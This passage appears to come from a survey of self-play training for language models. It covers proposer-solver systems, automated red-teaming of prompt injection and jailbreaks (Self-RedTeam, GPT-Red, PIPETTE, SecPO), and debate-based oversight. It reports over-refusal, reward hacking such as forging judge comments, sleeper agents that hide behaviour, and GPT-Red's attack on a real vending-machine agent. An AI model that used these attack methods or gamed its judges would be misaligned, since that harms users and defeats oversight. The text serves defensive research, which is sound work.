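Training can stagnate even when regret is measured accurately, because some regret never goes away. Suppose a maze has two identical doors, the goal is behind one of them at random, and there is time to open only one. The learner's average score can't rise above 0.5. PAIRED compares this average with the second solver's best attempt, which after several tries will almost certainly be 1. The builder therefore keeps getting a reward of about 0.5 for this maze, and will prefer it to a maze with a regret of 0.3 that the learner could master. Schmidhuber's curious agent has much the same problem when it gets stuck in front of a television showing noise. Learnability has the same flaw, since a task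 decided by a coin toss has p = 0.5, which gives the highest possible learnability.

Any adaptive method also makes training harder to keep stable. *Training Stability under Adaptive Curricula* (2026) describes how the learner's behaviour affects which levels come next, while those levels affect how it behaves. The learner's experience therefore changes with both its policy and the levels.

### Language models that set problems for each other

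Since 2025, researchers have applied the same idea to language models. A proposer writes problems, a solver tries to answer them, and both learn from the results. Often one model plays both roles. This appeals to researchers because people no longer have to write the training problems.

In *Absolute Zero* (2025), the same model sets and solves programming tasks. To set a task, it writes a short program and an input, and a computer runs the program to find the correct output. The computer rejects programs that fail to run, are unsafe or give different outputs on different runs. To solve a task, the model must work out the output from the program and input, an input from the program and output, or the program from examples of what it does.

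Running the program shows that a correct answer exists, which is part of what PAIRED's second solver does. But if a program thoroughly scrambles its input, no solver could realistically work out the output by reading the code. If the proposer's reward is simply the solver's failure rate, such a program earns the maximum reward and teaches the solver almost nothing. *Survive or Collapse* (2026) studies proposers rewarded for difficulty, together with a separate gate that decides which tasks enter the training data. A gate can keep useless tasks away from the solver, whereas PAIRED removes the proposer's incentive to create them.

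A common alternative is to reward the proposer for tasks near the limit of the solver's ability, much as learnability does. *Dr. Zero* (2026) applies this to models that answer questions by searching for information. As the solver improves, simple questions bring the proposer less reward, so it moves on to questions that take several searches.

R-Zero, another system from 2025, gives the proposer the highest reward when about half of the solver's attempts agree on an answer. It can't check answers by running a program, so it treats the solver's most common answer as correct. Its developers reported that a model with 4 billion parameters gained about 6.5 points on mathematics benchmarks. But as the questions became harder over three rounds of training, the share of these most common answers that were actually correct fell from 79% to 63%, so the solver was increasingly trained on its own wrong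 answers.

Difficulty is also only a rough guide to what a solver will learn from a task. A puzzle that it solves half the time may teach it a trick that is useful nowhere else. *CompassPlay* (2026) instead compares how training on a proposed task would change the solver's weights with how training on a fixed set of reference problems would change them. The proposer's reward is the cosine of the angle between the two directions of change, so it is highest when the task would move the weights in the same direction as the reference problems.

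For example, if a solver has two weights and the reference direction is (1, 0), a task that changes the weights by (0.6, 0.8) has a cosine of 0.6. A task that changes them by (3, 4) has the same cosine because it points the same way. A reward based only on the first component would be five times as large for the second task, so the proposer could raise its reward by finding tasks with bigger effects instead of more useful ones. The method ties the proposer's reward more closely to teaching, but for coding tasks, the reference problems and their solutions have to come from an outside source.

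In some of these systems, training in one role can also directly improve performance in the other. *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (2026) uses one model to write planning problems in words, along with a mathematical version and code that solves it. In its other role, the model sees only the words and has to reconstruct the rest. Both roles share the same weights, so practice at writing correct problems can make the model better at solving them, and vice versa. A maze builder and its learner are separate networks, so they don't directly improve each other in this way.

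None of these rewards is reliable if the system marks answers wrongly. When the solver writes code, marking usually means running a limited set of tests. *Propose, Solve, Verify* (2025) warns that a solver may learn to pass the tests without solving the problem, and that errors can carry over from one round to the next. It replaces the tests with formal verification, in which a program checks a proof that the code meets a written specification on every permitted input. The model improved over successive rounds and did much better than one trained only on the starting set of problems. The proof rules out code that only passes a few tests, but the specification can still leave out something the user needed.

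## Language models trained against automated attackers

Developers can also train a language model against inputs that another model generates to make it misbehave. This is adversarial training, as with image classifiers, but damaging inputs are harder to find because words, unlike pixel values, cannot be changed by small amounts. Developers therefore increasingly use a second language model that writes attacks, tests them and learns from the results.

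In a jailbreak, a user tries to get help that the model's maker trained it to refuse, such as instructions for making a weapon. In a prompt injection, an attacker tries to replace the instructions the model should follow. Users can try this directly, by typing a message that contradicts the developer's instructions. Attackers can also do it indirectly when the model is an agent, meaning that it acts through tools such as email or a web browser. They plant instructions in a page or message that the agent will read while working for someone else.

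A model can defeat a jailbreak by refusing, but *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that refusing is not enough against an indirect injection, because the user is innocent and still needs the task done. The agent has to ignore the planted instruction and use the rest of the page.

Red-teaming, which EU law requires of the makers of the most capable general-purpose models, used to depend mostly on people. *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) reports that when Gray Swan opened its public contest in September 2024, clever participants could usually jailbreak even the best-protected models within about a day. The top performer was a lawyer from Melbourne. Gray Swan's chief executive says models are now much more robust and attacks on agents take more technical skill, so fewer people are able and willing to attempt them. The October 2026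 contest offered $300,000 in prizes.

People also write too few attacks for large-scale training. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI's account of its automated attacker, notes that a model trained on a small set of attacks can quickly learn to resist those attacks while remaining vulnerable to attackers who adapt their methods.

### One model plays both sides

Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, trained one language model to attack itself, a method they call Self-RedTeam. Training starts from a list of short requests, half of them harmful and half harmless. The harmless ones resemble the harmful ones, as a request for a program that reads public government files resembles a request for one that deletes them. A round has four steps:

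1. The model, acting as the attacker, rewrites a request. It disguises a harmful request, or makes a harmless one look suspicious without changing what it asks for.
2. The same model, acting as the defender, answers the rewritten request without seeing the attacker's private reasoning.
3. A separate judge model decides whether the request was harmful, whether the answer was harmful and whether the answer was a refusal.
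4. Training rewards each role according to these labels and updates the model that both roles share.

The main reward has one part for avoiding harm and another for refusing only when appropriate. The attacker's score is the negative of the defender's. If each part is worth 1 point, the defender's scores are as follows.

| Request | Answer | Harm | Refusal | Defender's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
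| Harmful | Harmful help | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| Harmful | Refusal | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Harmless | Helpful answer | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Harmless | Refusal | 1 | −1 | 0 |

Without the harmless requests, the defender could get a perfect score by refusing everything. The attacker also earns a reward for preserving the intent of the original request, and both roles earn one for keeping their reasoning separate from their answer.

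### Why a defender at equilibrium would be safe

Liu and colleagues prove that if the attacker and defender reach a Nash equilibrium in an idealised version of this game, the defender's answer to every possible prompt is safe, including prompts that the attacker never sends. In this version, an unsafe answer scores −1, a refusal scores 0, and any other safe answer scores between 0 and 1. The defender is rewarded for a high average score and the attacker for a low one.

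At equilibrium, the defender must average at least 0, because otherwise it would gain by refusing every prompt, which always scores 0. If it gave an unsafe answer to even one prompt, the attacker could send that prompt every time and hold the defender to −1. The attacker would gain by doing so, which contradicts the equilibrium, so a defender at equilibrium gives no unsafe answer to any prompt.

The theorem describes an equilibrium, and Liu and colleagues do not claim that training reaches it. Self-play in Go never settled on a strategy that beats every opponent. An approximate equilibrium, in which neither side could gain much by changing strategy, would be almost as good. But checking that the attacker could not gain much would mean searching through every possible prompt, which is the problem the training was meant to solve.

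The proof also treats the defender's answer to each prompt as fixed, but language models usually pick their words partly at random. When answers vary, the same argument limits only the average score for each prompt. If a prompt gets an unsafe answer one time in ten and a very good safe answer the other nine times, its average is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. An attacker who can keep the defender's score below 0.8 with other prompts has no reason to use this one, so the game could be at equilibrium while the model still answers this prompt unsafely one time in ten.

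"Safe" here means safe according to the judge, which in the main experiments was WildGuard, a model with 7 billion parameters. If the judge misses a harmful answer, the attacker gets no reward for eliciting it, and training does not discourage the defender from giving it. A well-disguised request could also lead the judge to label the request harmless but the answer harmful. The two parts of the reward in the table would then cancel out, and the defender would score 0, the same as for refusing. The theorem requires every unsafe answer to score below 0, so it applies only if harm carries more weight than refusal in the reward. The measured improvements also appeared in tests that used other judges, and training with a newer judge improved eight of 11 measures further, so the improvements do not seem to come from quirks of WildGuard.

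Finally, the proof assumes an attacker that can send any prompt. The attacker used in training rewrites requests from a list, must keep their meaning, and can write only what a fairly small model can produce. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that, with such restrictions, the guarantee covers only attackers that obey them. The game also ends after one answer, while many real attackers work over several messages.

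The results fit these doubts. The table gives attack success rates (the share of test scenarios in which an attack achieved its goal) before and after Self-RedTeam training. All three attacks adapt to the model under test.

| Model | Attack over several messages | Repeated rewriting of one message | Automatic optimisation of one message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion parameters | 88% → 62% | 29.7% → 14.8% | 51.8% → 45.2% |
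| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 88% → 80% | 30.5% → 18.5% | 55.5% → 33.6% |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 76% → 66% | 21.8% → 10.8% | 17.0% → 10.5% |

Training helped in every case. For the two larger models, the relative improvement was smallest against attacks spread over several messages, which the game did not include.

Training both sides together is better supported than the guarantee. On a set of disguised harmful requests, the largest Qwen model originally gave harmful answers 74.2% of the time. Training it on a fixed collection of attacks lowered this to 50.5%, and self-play lowered it to 37.2%. Self-play also made the attacker's tactics more varied. When the attacker trained against a fixed defender, a single tactic made up 86.3% of its attacks, while in self-play no tactic exceeded 30%.

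### One round of GPT-Red's training

Self-RedTeam's experiments took two to four hours each on four processors. In July 2026 OpenAI described GPT-Red, an attacker trained with roughly as much computation as the reinforcement learning stage of OpenAI's recent GPT-5 models. GPT-Red started from the weights of GPT-5.5, OpenAI's best model at the time, and trained against a varied population of defenders. It practiced mainly prompt injection and some jailbreaks.

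The threat model allows GPT-Red to change one tool result, such as a single search result or email, or a few unimportant files. It may not change the user's standing instructions or the way a tool works. GPT-Red usually sees the user's latest message and the original text where its attack will go, and it can test a limited number of drafts on the defender. It sometimes sees everything the defender did in response, and often the probabilities of the defender's words. Few outside attackers would have this much information, but providing it while strictly limiting what the attacker may change seems right for training, where the developer wants a strong opponent.

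One round goes as follows:

1. The program picks a task, such as answering a question from a set of files, and a defender to carry it out.
2. It chooses where the attack will go and gives GPT-Red a goal, such as getting the defender to send simulated private data to an outsider.
3. GPT-Red writes a draft, tests it on the defender, revises it and submits a final version. The program discards the test runs.
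4. The program checks that the attack is valid. An invalid attack earns nothing.
5. The program inserts the attack, and the defender continues its task from that point.
6. The program checks whether the attack achieved its goal and whether the defender completed the user's task.
7. Reinforcement learning updates both models.

GPT-Red earns its reward if its attack follows the rules and succeeds, and the defender earns its reward if it ignores the attack and finishes the user's task. If the defender resists the attack but abandons the task, neither earns its reward, so the game is usually not zero-sum. Jailbreaks involve no innocent user, and there the rewards are directly opposed. GPT-Red tries to raise the defender's score on a scoring guide that measures how close its answer comes to the most harmful one possible, while the defender tries to lower that score.

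The validity check helps stop the attacker from learning to win by changing things that no outsider controls, much as regret helps stop a maze builder rewarded for the solver's failure from walling off the goal. Ordinary code and language models together enforce the rules, for example by rejecting an attack that is too long or does not match the tool's output format. When GPT-Red replaces an image, the new one must keep the facts that the defender needs. In jailbreak training, further filters reject conversations that no real user would plausibly have, as well as requests that already contain the forbidden material and only ask the defender to rework it.

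In early runs with one defender, GPT-Red's predecessors often ended up repeating a narrow class of attacks. Using several defenders with different strengths encouraged the attacker to look for each one's weaknesses. After one run against nine fixed defenders, attacks that worked on one often failed on the others. Simulated robots benefited similarly from a population of adversaries, but in the language-model work the population is made up of defenders.

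Wallace and colleagues also ran smaller experiments to find out what self-play adds. They trained defenders against a fixed language model that wrote attacks, against a fixed model that could also test its drafts, and against an attacker that learned during training. The learning attacker produced the fastest improvement and the most robust defender. Later versions of that attacker were better than earlier ones against almost every version of the defender. This is evidence against a cycle in which each new strategy beats only the one before it. An attacker trained against a fixed defender did well against that defender but worse against others.

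### GPT-Red against people and against GPT-5.6

To compare GPT-Red with people, Wallace and colleagues reused the scenarios of a public contest held in late 2025. They replaced the human-written attacks with new ones that models wrote against GPT-5.1. GPT-5.5 did about as well as the human contestants when it wrote each attack without testing, and better when it could test drafts. GPT-Red succeeded in far more scenarios than either GPT-5.5 or the contestants. Wallace and colleagues add that people may still find kinds of attack that GPT-Red would not generate.

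GPT-Red also beat a system it had not trained on. It practised on a simulation of an AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office, then attacked the real agent. GPT-Red cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, ordered a new item worth over $100 to be sold at the same price, and cancelled another customer's order. In ten tests that involved stealing data from a coding agent, GPT-5.5 did about as well as GPT-Red on the easy ones but stalled on the harder ones.

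OpenAI then included GPT-Red's attacks in GPT-5.6's training, as it had included attacks from GPT-Red's weaker predecessors since GPT-5.2. The table gives the main results.

| Test | Result for GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|
| New attacks by GPT-Red in the contest's scenarios | Fewer than 4% succeeded |
| Attacks that people wrote for the contest | None succeeded |
| GPT-Red's strongest attacks, and kinds of task left out of training | Resisted between just over 50% and 89%, depending on the test |
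| A hard class of direct injection | Resisted 95.9%, compared with 5.2% for GPT-5.1 |

The third row best shows what remains unsolved. OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half of a set of attacks and tested it on the stronger half, and it also left out whole areas such as coding. On the worst of these tests, nearly half of the attacks may still work. The perfect score against people is less impressive because the contestants wrote their attacks for older models and could not adapt them to GPT-5.6. The result under 4% comes from an adaptive attacker, but its attacks had helped to train the model. These tests leave out the protective software that surrounds the model in real products, so failure rates there should be lower.

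The comparison with GPT-5.1 also does not separate the effect of GPT-Red from that of other changes between the two models. Wallace and colleagues write that robustness "remains far from solved". GPT-Red has had less training on images, on attacks over several messages and on jailbreaks, so GPT-5.6 probably gained less protection in those areas.

### When more attacks gave a weaker defence

He et al. tested whether an attacker that succeeds more often also provides better training data. They ran two published attack generators, PISmith and RL-Hammer, against the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B on 560 practice tasks. PISmith hijacked the model on 68.75% of the tasks and produced 7,132 successful attacks, while RL-Hammer hijacked it on 33.39% and produced 4,282. They then trained one copy of the model on each set of attacks and tested both copies against three attack methods not used in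 training either copy.

Training on the larger collection of attacks gave the weaker defence. In the worst case, attacks succeeded on 47.5% of the test tasks against the copy trained on PISmith's attacks, compared with 27.5% against the other copy. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, calculates that these rates represent 19 and 11 tasks out of only 40. Zorz and colleagues had chosen those 40 because simple attacks already worked on them, so the rates don't show how often attacks would succeed in ordinary use.

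They repeated the comparison with a second model, Llama-8B, and with a second training method, in which the agent copies recorded examples of correct behaviour. The last column is for their own attack generator.

| Model and training | RL-Hammer's attacks | PISmith's attacks | PIPETTE's attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 27.5% | 47.5% | 20.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, copying examples | 15.0% | 12.5% | 2.5% |
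| Llama-8B, reinforcement learning | 25.0% | 27.5% | 10.0% |
| Llama-8B, copying examples | 15.0% | 20.0% | 5.0% |

PISmith's collection did worse in three of the four settings, but two of those differences were only one or two tasks. The safe conclusion is that many more successful attacks did not produce a better defence.

The likely reason is repetition, since an attack generator that finds a trick that works can earn its reward by using it on task after task. Both generators include some pressure towards variety, but this variety is measured in the wording, so rephrasing the same trick can be enough. He and colleagues had a language model describe how each attack worked, reduced the descriptions to a short list of basic strategies, and scored how well the list explained attacks from another source. On a scale from 0 to 1, the score for RL-Hammer's list for Qwen3-4B levelled off at about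 0.2 early in training, while PISmith's stagnated or got slightly worse. Nobody has checked this measure against human judgement, and He and colleagues do not claim that repetition is the only cause.

Their generator gets an extra reward for new strategies:

extra reward = success × (1 − how well known strategies explain the attack)

Success is scored as 1 or 0. A successful attack receives only 0.1 extra if the list explains it almost completely (0.9), but 0.8 if the list barely explains it (0.2). A failed attack receives nothing, however original it is. The program regularly updates the list and keeps the old entries, so the generator can't keep gaining reward by repeating a new trick or returning to an old one. The resulting list explained the outside attacks much better, at about 0.6. PIPETTE collected 8,299 attacks on Qwen3-4B, even more than PISmith, and gave the best defence in all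 four settings, so a large collection doesn't weaken the defence if it is varied.

PIPETTE makes only one pass of attack and defence training. Its generator attacks the unprotected model, so it can't find weaknesses that appear only after the defence training. An attacker that trains alongside its defender, as in Self-RedTeam, can find these weaknesses.

### Training on perturbed internal representations

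Another method needs less computation because no attack has to be written as text. A language model turns each token (a word or part of a word) into a list of numbers, which its layers then transform step by step. Unlike words, these numbers can change by small amounts, so a program can use projected gradient descent, as it would for a picture, to find the small shift that most increases the chance of a harmful answer. Training then teaches the model to refuse despite the shift. Researchers call this continuous adversarial training when they shift the numbers for the input tokens, and latent adversarial training when they shift the numbers in a later layer. The shifted numbers usually match no actual text, so it is not obvious why the training should help against real prompts. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (Fu and Wang,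 2026) offers a partial explanation. For a much simplified model, it proves an upper limit on the error under attack, and this limit falls as the shifts used in training get larger.

Latent attacks can also be repetitive. In *Target-Free Latent Safety Alignment*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) observe that most latent methods push the model towards one fixed harmful answer or remove its tendency to refuse in one fixed way. They instead train several shifts in the model's internal activations at once, rewarding them for changing its behaviour strongly and in different directions. This made the model more robust to jailbreaks.

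Any form of adversarial training can miss behaviour that its attacks do not bring out. Hubinger and colleagues reported in *Sleeper Agents* (2024) that adversarial training could leave an implanted hidden behaviour in place and teach the model to conceal it better. Sheshadri and colleagues later found that latent adversarial training removed such behaviours more effectively, even when the trigger was unknown.

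### Refusing too much

The defender in Liu and colleagues' proof that always refuses is safe but useless, and training can drift towards it. Liu and colleagues compared their method, Self-RedTeam, with latent adversarial training. On Llama 3.1 8B, latent adversarial training almost eliminated harmful answers, but it also cut the share of harmless requests that the model answered from 92.4% to 0.4%. On a Qwen model, that share fell from 94.8% to 55.2%. With Self-RedTeam, both models still answered about 95% of harmless requests.

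Such a collapse is avoidable, but it can happen even when a method includes protection against it. In *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026) modified continuous adversarial training to give more weight to the attacks that the model handled worst. Llama 3 8B trained with one version of the method resisted every attack in the test but answered only 65% of 40 simple, harmless questions. Another version let 4.5% of attacks through and left the model about as helpful as one trained without the extra weighting.

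Private reasoning also seems to help models avoid refusing harmless requests. When Liu and colleagues removed it from Self-RedTeam, the Llama model complied with only 52.8% of harmless requests that sounded suspicious, compared with 93.6% when it could reason first. The difference was much smaller for the largest Qwen model.

An overly cautious agent abandons tasks. With no attack present, Llama-8B completed 40.2% of He and colleagues' ordinary tasks before any defence training, and 16.5% after it was trained to copy examples based on PISmith's attacks. Reinforcement learning did less damage, but it gives one reward for a whole task. An agent that resists an attack and then stops too soon gets the same zero as one that obeys the attacker, so the reward doesn't indicate which step was wrong.

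PIPETTE adds a reward for each token. Because the developer knows during training exactly what the attacker planted, the program can calculate how likely each token would be if someone had warned the model to ignore the planted instruction, and how likely if someone had told it to obey. The reward is the logarithm of the first probability divided by the second. A token with a probability of 0.6 after the warning and 0.2 after the instruction to obey gets log 3, or about 1.1. A token with probabilities of 0.1 and 0.4 gets about −1.4. The agent also learns to check, before each action, whether the action serves the user's request. After this training, Qwen3-4B completed 64.9% of ordinary tasks, up from 61.9%, and Llama-8B completed 41.2%, so the defence did not reduce either model's performance on this measure.

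Wallace and colleagues say they measured over-refusal in GPT-5.6, but they publish no figures for it. Without those figures, it is hard to tell how much of the model's resistance to jailbreaks comes from better judgement and how much from caution.

### Attackers who keep trying

As with image classifiers, results against fixed attacks are a poor guide to how well a model resists attackers who adapt. In *SecPO*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) examined Meta-SecAlign, until then the best-defended openly available model. Its developers had reported that fixed injections succeeded less than 10% of the time, but the strongest adaptive attacks succeed more than 95% of the time.

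Chen and colleagues found two causes. The first was that Meta-SecAlign had been trained only on weak, ready-made attacks, so they used a language model to search for stronger ones, keeping the best of 240 attempts. The second was the loss, which rewards correct answers but also keeps the trained model's behaviour close to the original model's on the same input, so that it stays useful. The original model obeys injections, so when the input contains one, the loss partly encourages the trained model to obey it too.

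The remedy is to compare the trained model's behaviour on the attacked input with the original model's behaviour on the clean input. The developer has both versions of the input because the developer planted the injection. Suppose the original model is ten times as likely to obey the attacker as to answer correctly when the injection is present, and 1,000 times as likely to answer correctly when it is absent. After some training, the model is 100 times as likely to answer correctly as to obey the attacker, even with the injection present. This is a thousandfold improvement on the starting point, so training eases off under the old loss. The new loss keeps the training signal stronger because the model is still ten times short of the target.

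Training on the stronger attacks cut attack success rates by a factor of 1.5 to 14.5, depending on the test, and the new loss cut them by a further factor of 2.4 to 4.6. An attacker allowed 800 attempts on each task succeeded on 8.8% of tasks, compared with 78.8% against Meta-SecAlign.

He and colleagues ran gentler tests, with about 250 attempts per task and a small model writing the attacks. They succeeded against a version of Meta-SecAlign on only 12.5% of tasks, and against PIPETTE's agents on between 0% and 10%, depending on the model and the attack. Both papers defended Qwen3.6-27B, and attacks on PIPETTE's version succeeded on at most 5% of tasks. That figure is not directly comparable with the 8.8% above, which comes from an attacker with more than three times as many attempts. A defence can look fairly good against one attacker and very poor against a more persistent one, so a success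 rate means little without the number of attempts allowed.

Persistence matters because an attacker needs only one success. If each attempt on a model had an independent 4% chance of working, an attacker who made 20 attempts would have a 56% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, because attacks never work on some tasks and soon work on others. Even so, the success rate per attempt can make a model seem much safer than it is for someone whose agent reads thousands of emails from strangers.

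### The hazard of owning a strong attacker

A good automated attacker is useful to criminals for the same reasons it is useful to developers. GPT-Red works on models and systems it did not train against, including a real vending machine. OpenAI can train GPT-5.6 to resist it, but that training does not protect other companies' models or older ones still in use. When Wallace and colleagues replayed a set of GPT-Red's attacks, the attacks succeeded up to nearly twice as often on earlier GPT-5 models as on later ones. If someone stole GPT-Red, people whose models had never trained against it would be most exposed.

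Self-RedTeam uses the same weights for the attacker and the defender, so anyone who publishes the trained defender also publishes the attacker. Running the model as the attacker requires only the attacker's instructions. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that its attacks could work against less secure models, but argue that finding weaknesses first is worth the risk. Chen and colleagues released the injections they used to train their model so that others could get much of the benefit without paying for the search. This helps small developers, but it also gives attackers a collection of injections selected for strength.

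Keeping Self-RedTeam secret would offer limited protection, since reproducing it takes only four processors and a few hours. Secrecy makes more sense for a system like GPT-Red, which few organisations could afford to reproduce. Wallace and colleagues hope for a cycle in which each more robust model helps to train a stronger attacker, which then hardens the next model. Each round would also give OpenAI a more dangerous attacker, so the security around it would have to improve at the same pace.

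## Debates between models before a weaker judge

Self-RedTeam depends on a judge model that can recognise a harmful answer. Harder tasks may have no such judge. A person may be unable to tell whether a thousand-page proof is correct, or whether a plan has a hidden flaw, if the system that wrote it knows more than they do. Researchers call the problem of supervising such systems scalable oversight. One proposal is to have two models argue in front of a judge, so that their arguments reveal information the judge would not find alone.

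### One line of argument

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed training models by self-play on a zero-sum game:

1. Two debaters see a question and each state an answer. The answers may be the same.
2. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a fixed number.
3. A person reads the debate and decides which debater gave the most true and useful information. That debater wins.

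After training, the developer can simply ask a debater for its answer, without running a debate.

The proposal depends on the claim that lying in this game is harder than refuting a lie. If that is true, a liar will usually lose to a capable opponent, and both debaters do best by telling the truth as convincingly as they can.

Suppose Alice and Bob are debating where the judge should go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. Each debater gives only the strongest reply to the last point, rather than listing every argument about beaches and prices, and one who switches to Hawaii halfway through has conceded. A short debate can therefore stand in for an enormous tree of possible arguments. Similarly, a Go novice who can't judge a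 single move can still count the score at the end and see who won.

### What a limited judge could settle

To study the game mathematically, Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with a program that runs in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. Alone, this judge can answer only questions it can work out quickly. With one adviser, it can also settle questions whose answers have a proof it can check quickly. With two debaters who play optimally, it can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One such problem is whether the first player can force a win in a game of Go with a limited number of moves.

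Counting prime numbers shows how a debate can help a weaker judge. There are 168 primes up to 1,000, but suppose Alice says there are 170. She must then say how many are in each half of the range. Her two counts have to add up to 170, so at least one is wrong. Bob picks a wrong one, and Alice has to split that half again. After about ten splits they disagree about a single number, and the judge checks whether it is prime. For a range up to 2³⁰⁰, about 300 splits would be enough, although nobody could check all those numbers one by one.

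The theorem assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power, which matters because Bob has to know which half contains the false count. Irving and colleagues present the result as an analogy, not as a prediction about real models or human judges.

### Six pixels of a handwritten digit

Their only experiment used pictures of handwritten digits. The judge was a network already trained to recognise a digit from a few randomly chosen bright pixels. Two debaters saw the whole picture, and one argued for the correct digit while the other argued for a false one. They took turns revealing pixels, using a tree search to choose them. The judge then picked whichever of the two digits better fitted the revealed pixels. The experimenters tried all nine false digits for each picture and counted a win for the honest debater only if every false digit lost.

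| Pixels revealed | Judge's accuracy on random pixels | Honest wins if the liar may change digit | Honest wins if the liar must name a digit first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

Debate helped a lot, but mainly when the liar had to commit to one answer. The test also favoured the honest debater more than a verbal argument would, because neither debater could fake a pixel. However, the rule that debaters could reveal only bright pixels favoured the liar, since the honest debater could not refute a claimed 8 by showing a dark spot where an 8 would have a stroke. Most successful lies claimed that the digit was an 8 or a 9.

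### Hidden stories and visible problems

By 2024 language models could hold such debates in words. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used multiple-choice questions about science-fiction stories. The debaters could read the story, but the judge could not. Each debater argued for one of two answers over three rounds, and a program marked which of their quotations came from the text. For comparison, the judge also answered without help, or after questioning a single model that had been assigned an answer to argue for, which was wrong half of the time. This second method is called consultancy.

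| Help given to the judge | Model judge | Human judges |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 60% |
| Consultancy | 54% | 78% |
| Debate | 76% | 88% |

A model judge that could read the story scored 92.5%, so debate recovered much of the missing information but not all of it.

Khan and colleagues also made the debaters more persuasive by generating up to 16 drafts of each argument and choosing the one most likely to convince a judge. The judge's accuracy rose when debaters became more persuasive, but fell when consultants became more persuasive. In a debate, the extra skill helped the honest side more. A consultant with the wrong answer has no opponent, so a more skilled one misleads the judge more often.

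The method relied heavily on the verified quotations. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that without them, a liar could invent a different story, and a judge who had not read the real one could not tell. The judge was weaker only in what it knew, whereas a future supervisor may see everything the model sees and still be unable to follow the reasoning.

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, also tested that situation, using nine tasks with 128 questions each, four judge models, and Gemini 1.5 Pro as the debater. On three tasks the debaters could read an article that the judge could not. Debate again beat both consultancy and having the judge guess without the article, for every judge except the weakest. Giving the judge the article worked better still.

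When the judge could see the whole problem, as in mathematics and logic, debate still beat consultancy but was hardly better than letting the judge answer alone. As a judge, GPT-3.5 did somewhat better with debate than alone, and Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no significant difference. The weakest judge, Gemma 7B, did worse with debate, as did Gemini 1.5 Pro when it judged copies of itself. On questions with pictures, debate made no significant difference.

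The researchers read 12 debates about logic problems in which the judge, Gemini 1.5 Pro, chose the wrong side. In 11 of them the judge made a logical error of its own, often after the losing debater had correctly pointed out the flaw. A debater can therefore refute a false argument and still lose if the judge can't follow the refutation.

Consultancy is a weak baseline when the consultant has to defend a wrong answer half of the time. In a fairer comparison, the model argued for the answer it would have chosen itself. Judges then did slightly better with consultancy when the model was right, but much better with debate when it was wrong. The cases where the model is wrong matter more for training, because a judge who accepts wrong answers rewards the model for giving them.

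### When a critic helps

Two experiments from 2026 help explain these mixed results. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) let one model propose an answer and another agree or disagree with it, so neither had to defend something it thought false. They tested five pairs of debater and judge on programming and visual logic puzzles. In three pairs, the judge did better with debate than with consultancy, by 7 to 16 points on a score that weighs correct and incorrect answers equally, mostly because it rejected more wrong answers.

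Debate made no difference in the other two pairs, where the critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's objection instead of checking it. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but the explanation also fits the logic debates of 2024, in which the judge had a good objection and failed to use it. Further rounds of rebuttal had no measurable effect, so a single critique may be enough when no model is being trained on the outcome.

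People may benefit more from debates than small models do. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked 507 people about little-known science and technology, such as mirror life. About half started with a false belief about their topic. Reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while accuracy after consultancy was about 50%. The result is still modest, since random guessing would score 50%.

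Among model judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though this could be chance, and the small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. A developer who automates the judging to save money therefore can't assume that results with human judges will hold for model judges.

### Training on the judge's verdict

In all these tests, researchers asked already trained models to argue. The 2018 proposal was to train the debaters on the judge's verdicts, which rewards them for finding and exploiting the judge's weaknesses. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model raises its reward without doing the task better.

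Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class to solve mathematics problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as judge. In the baseline, the judge saw only the solution. In debate, one copy of the model, Alice, wrote the solution, and a second copy, Bob, criticised it before the judge decided. The judge voted eight times on each solution, and each copy's reward was its share of the votes, so six votes for Alice gave Alice 0.75 and Bob 0.25. The researchers used the true answers only to measure progress.

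Without a critic, the model soon learned to hack the judge. It inserted comments falsely attributed to the judge or to Bob, and by 30% of the way through training it did so in about 90% of its solutions. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% instead of 72.6% and stayed near that level. Training on the true answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed a little under half of the gap. The stability matters more than the higher peak, because a developer who lacks the true answers would not know when to stop the run without a critic.

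In 2018, Irving and colleagues worried about a cycle in which debaters become honest, forget how to expose lies, and then lose to one that starts lying again. The 2026 team matched earlier and later versions of Alice and Bob against each other and found no clear cycling. That is reassuring, but Irving and colleagues also drew confidence from AlphaZero's success, and KataGo's losses have since shown that self-play can leave large weaknesses that ordinary matches do not reveal.

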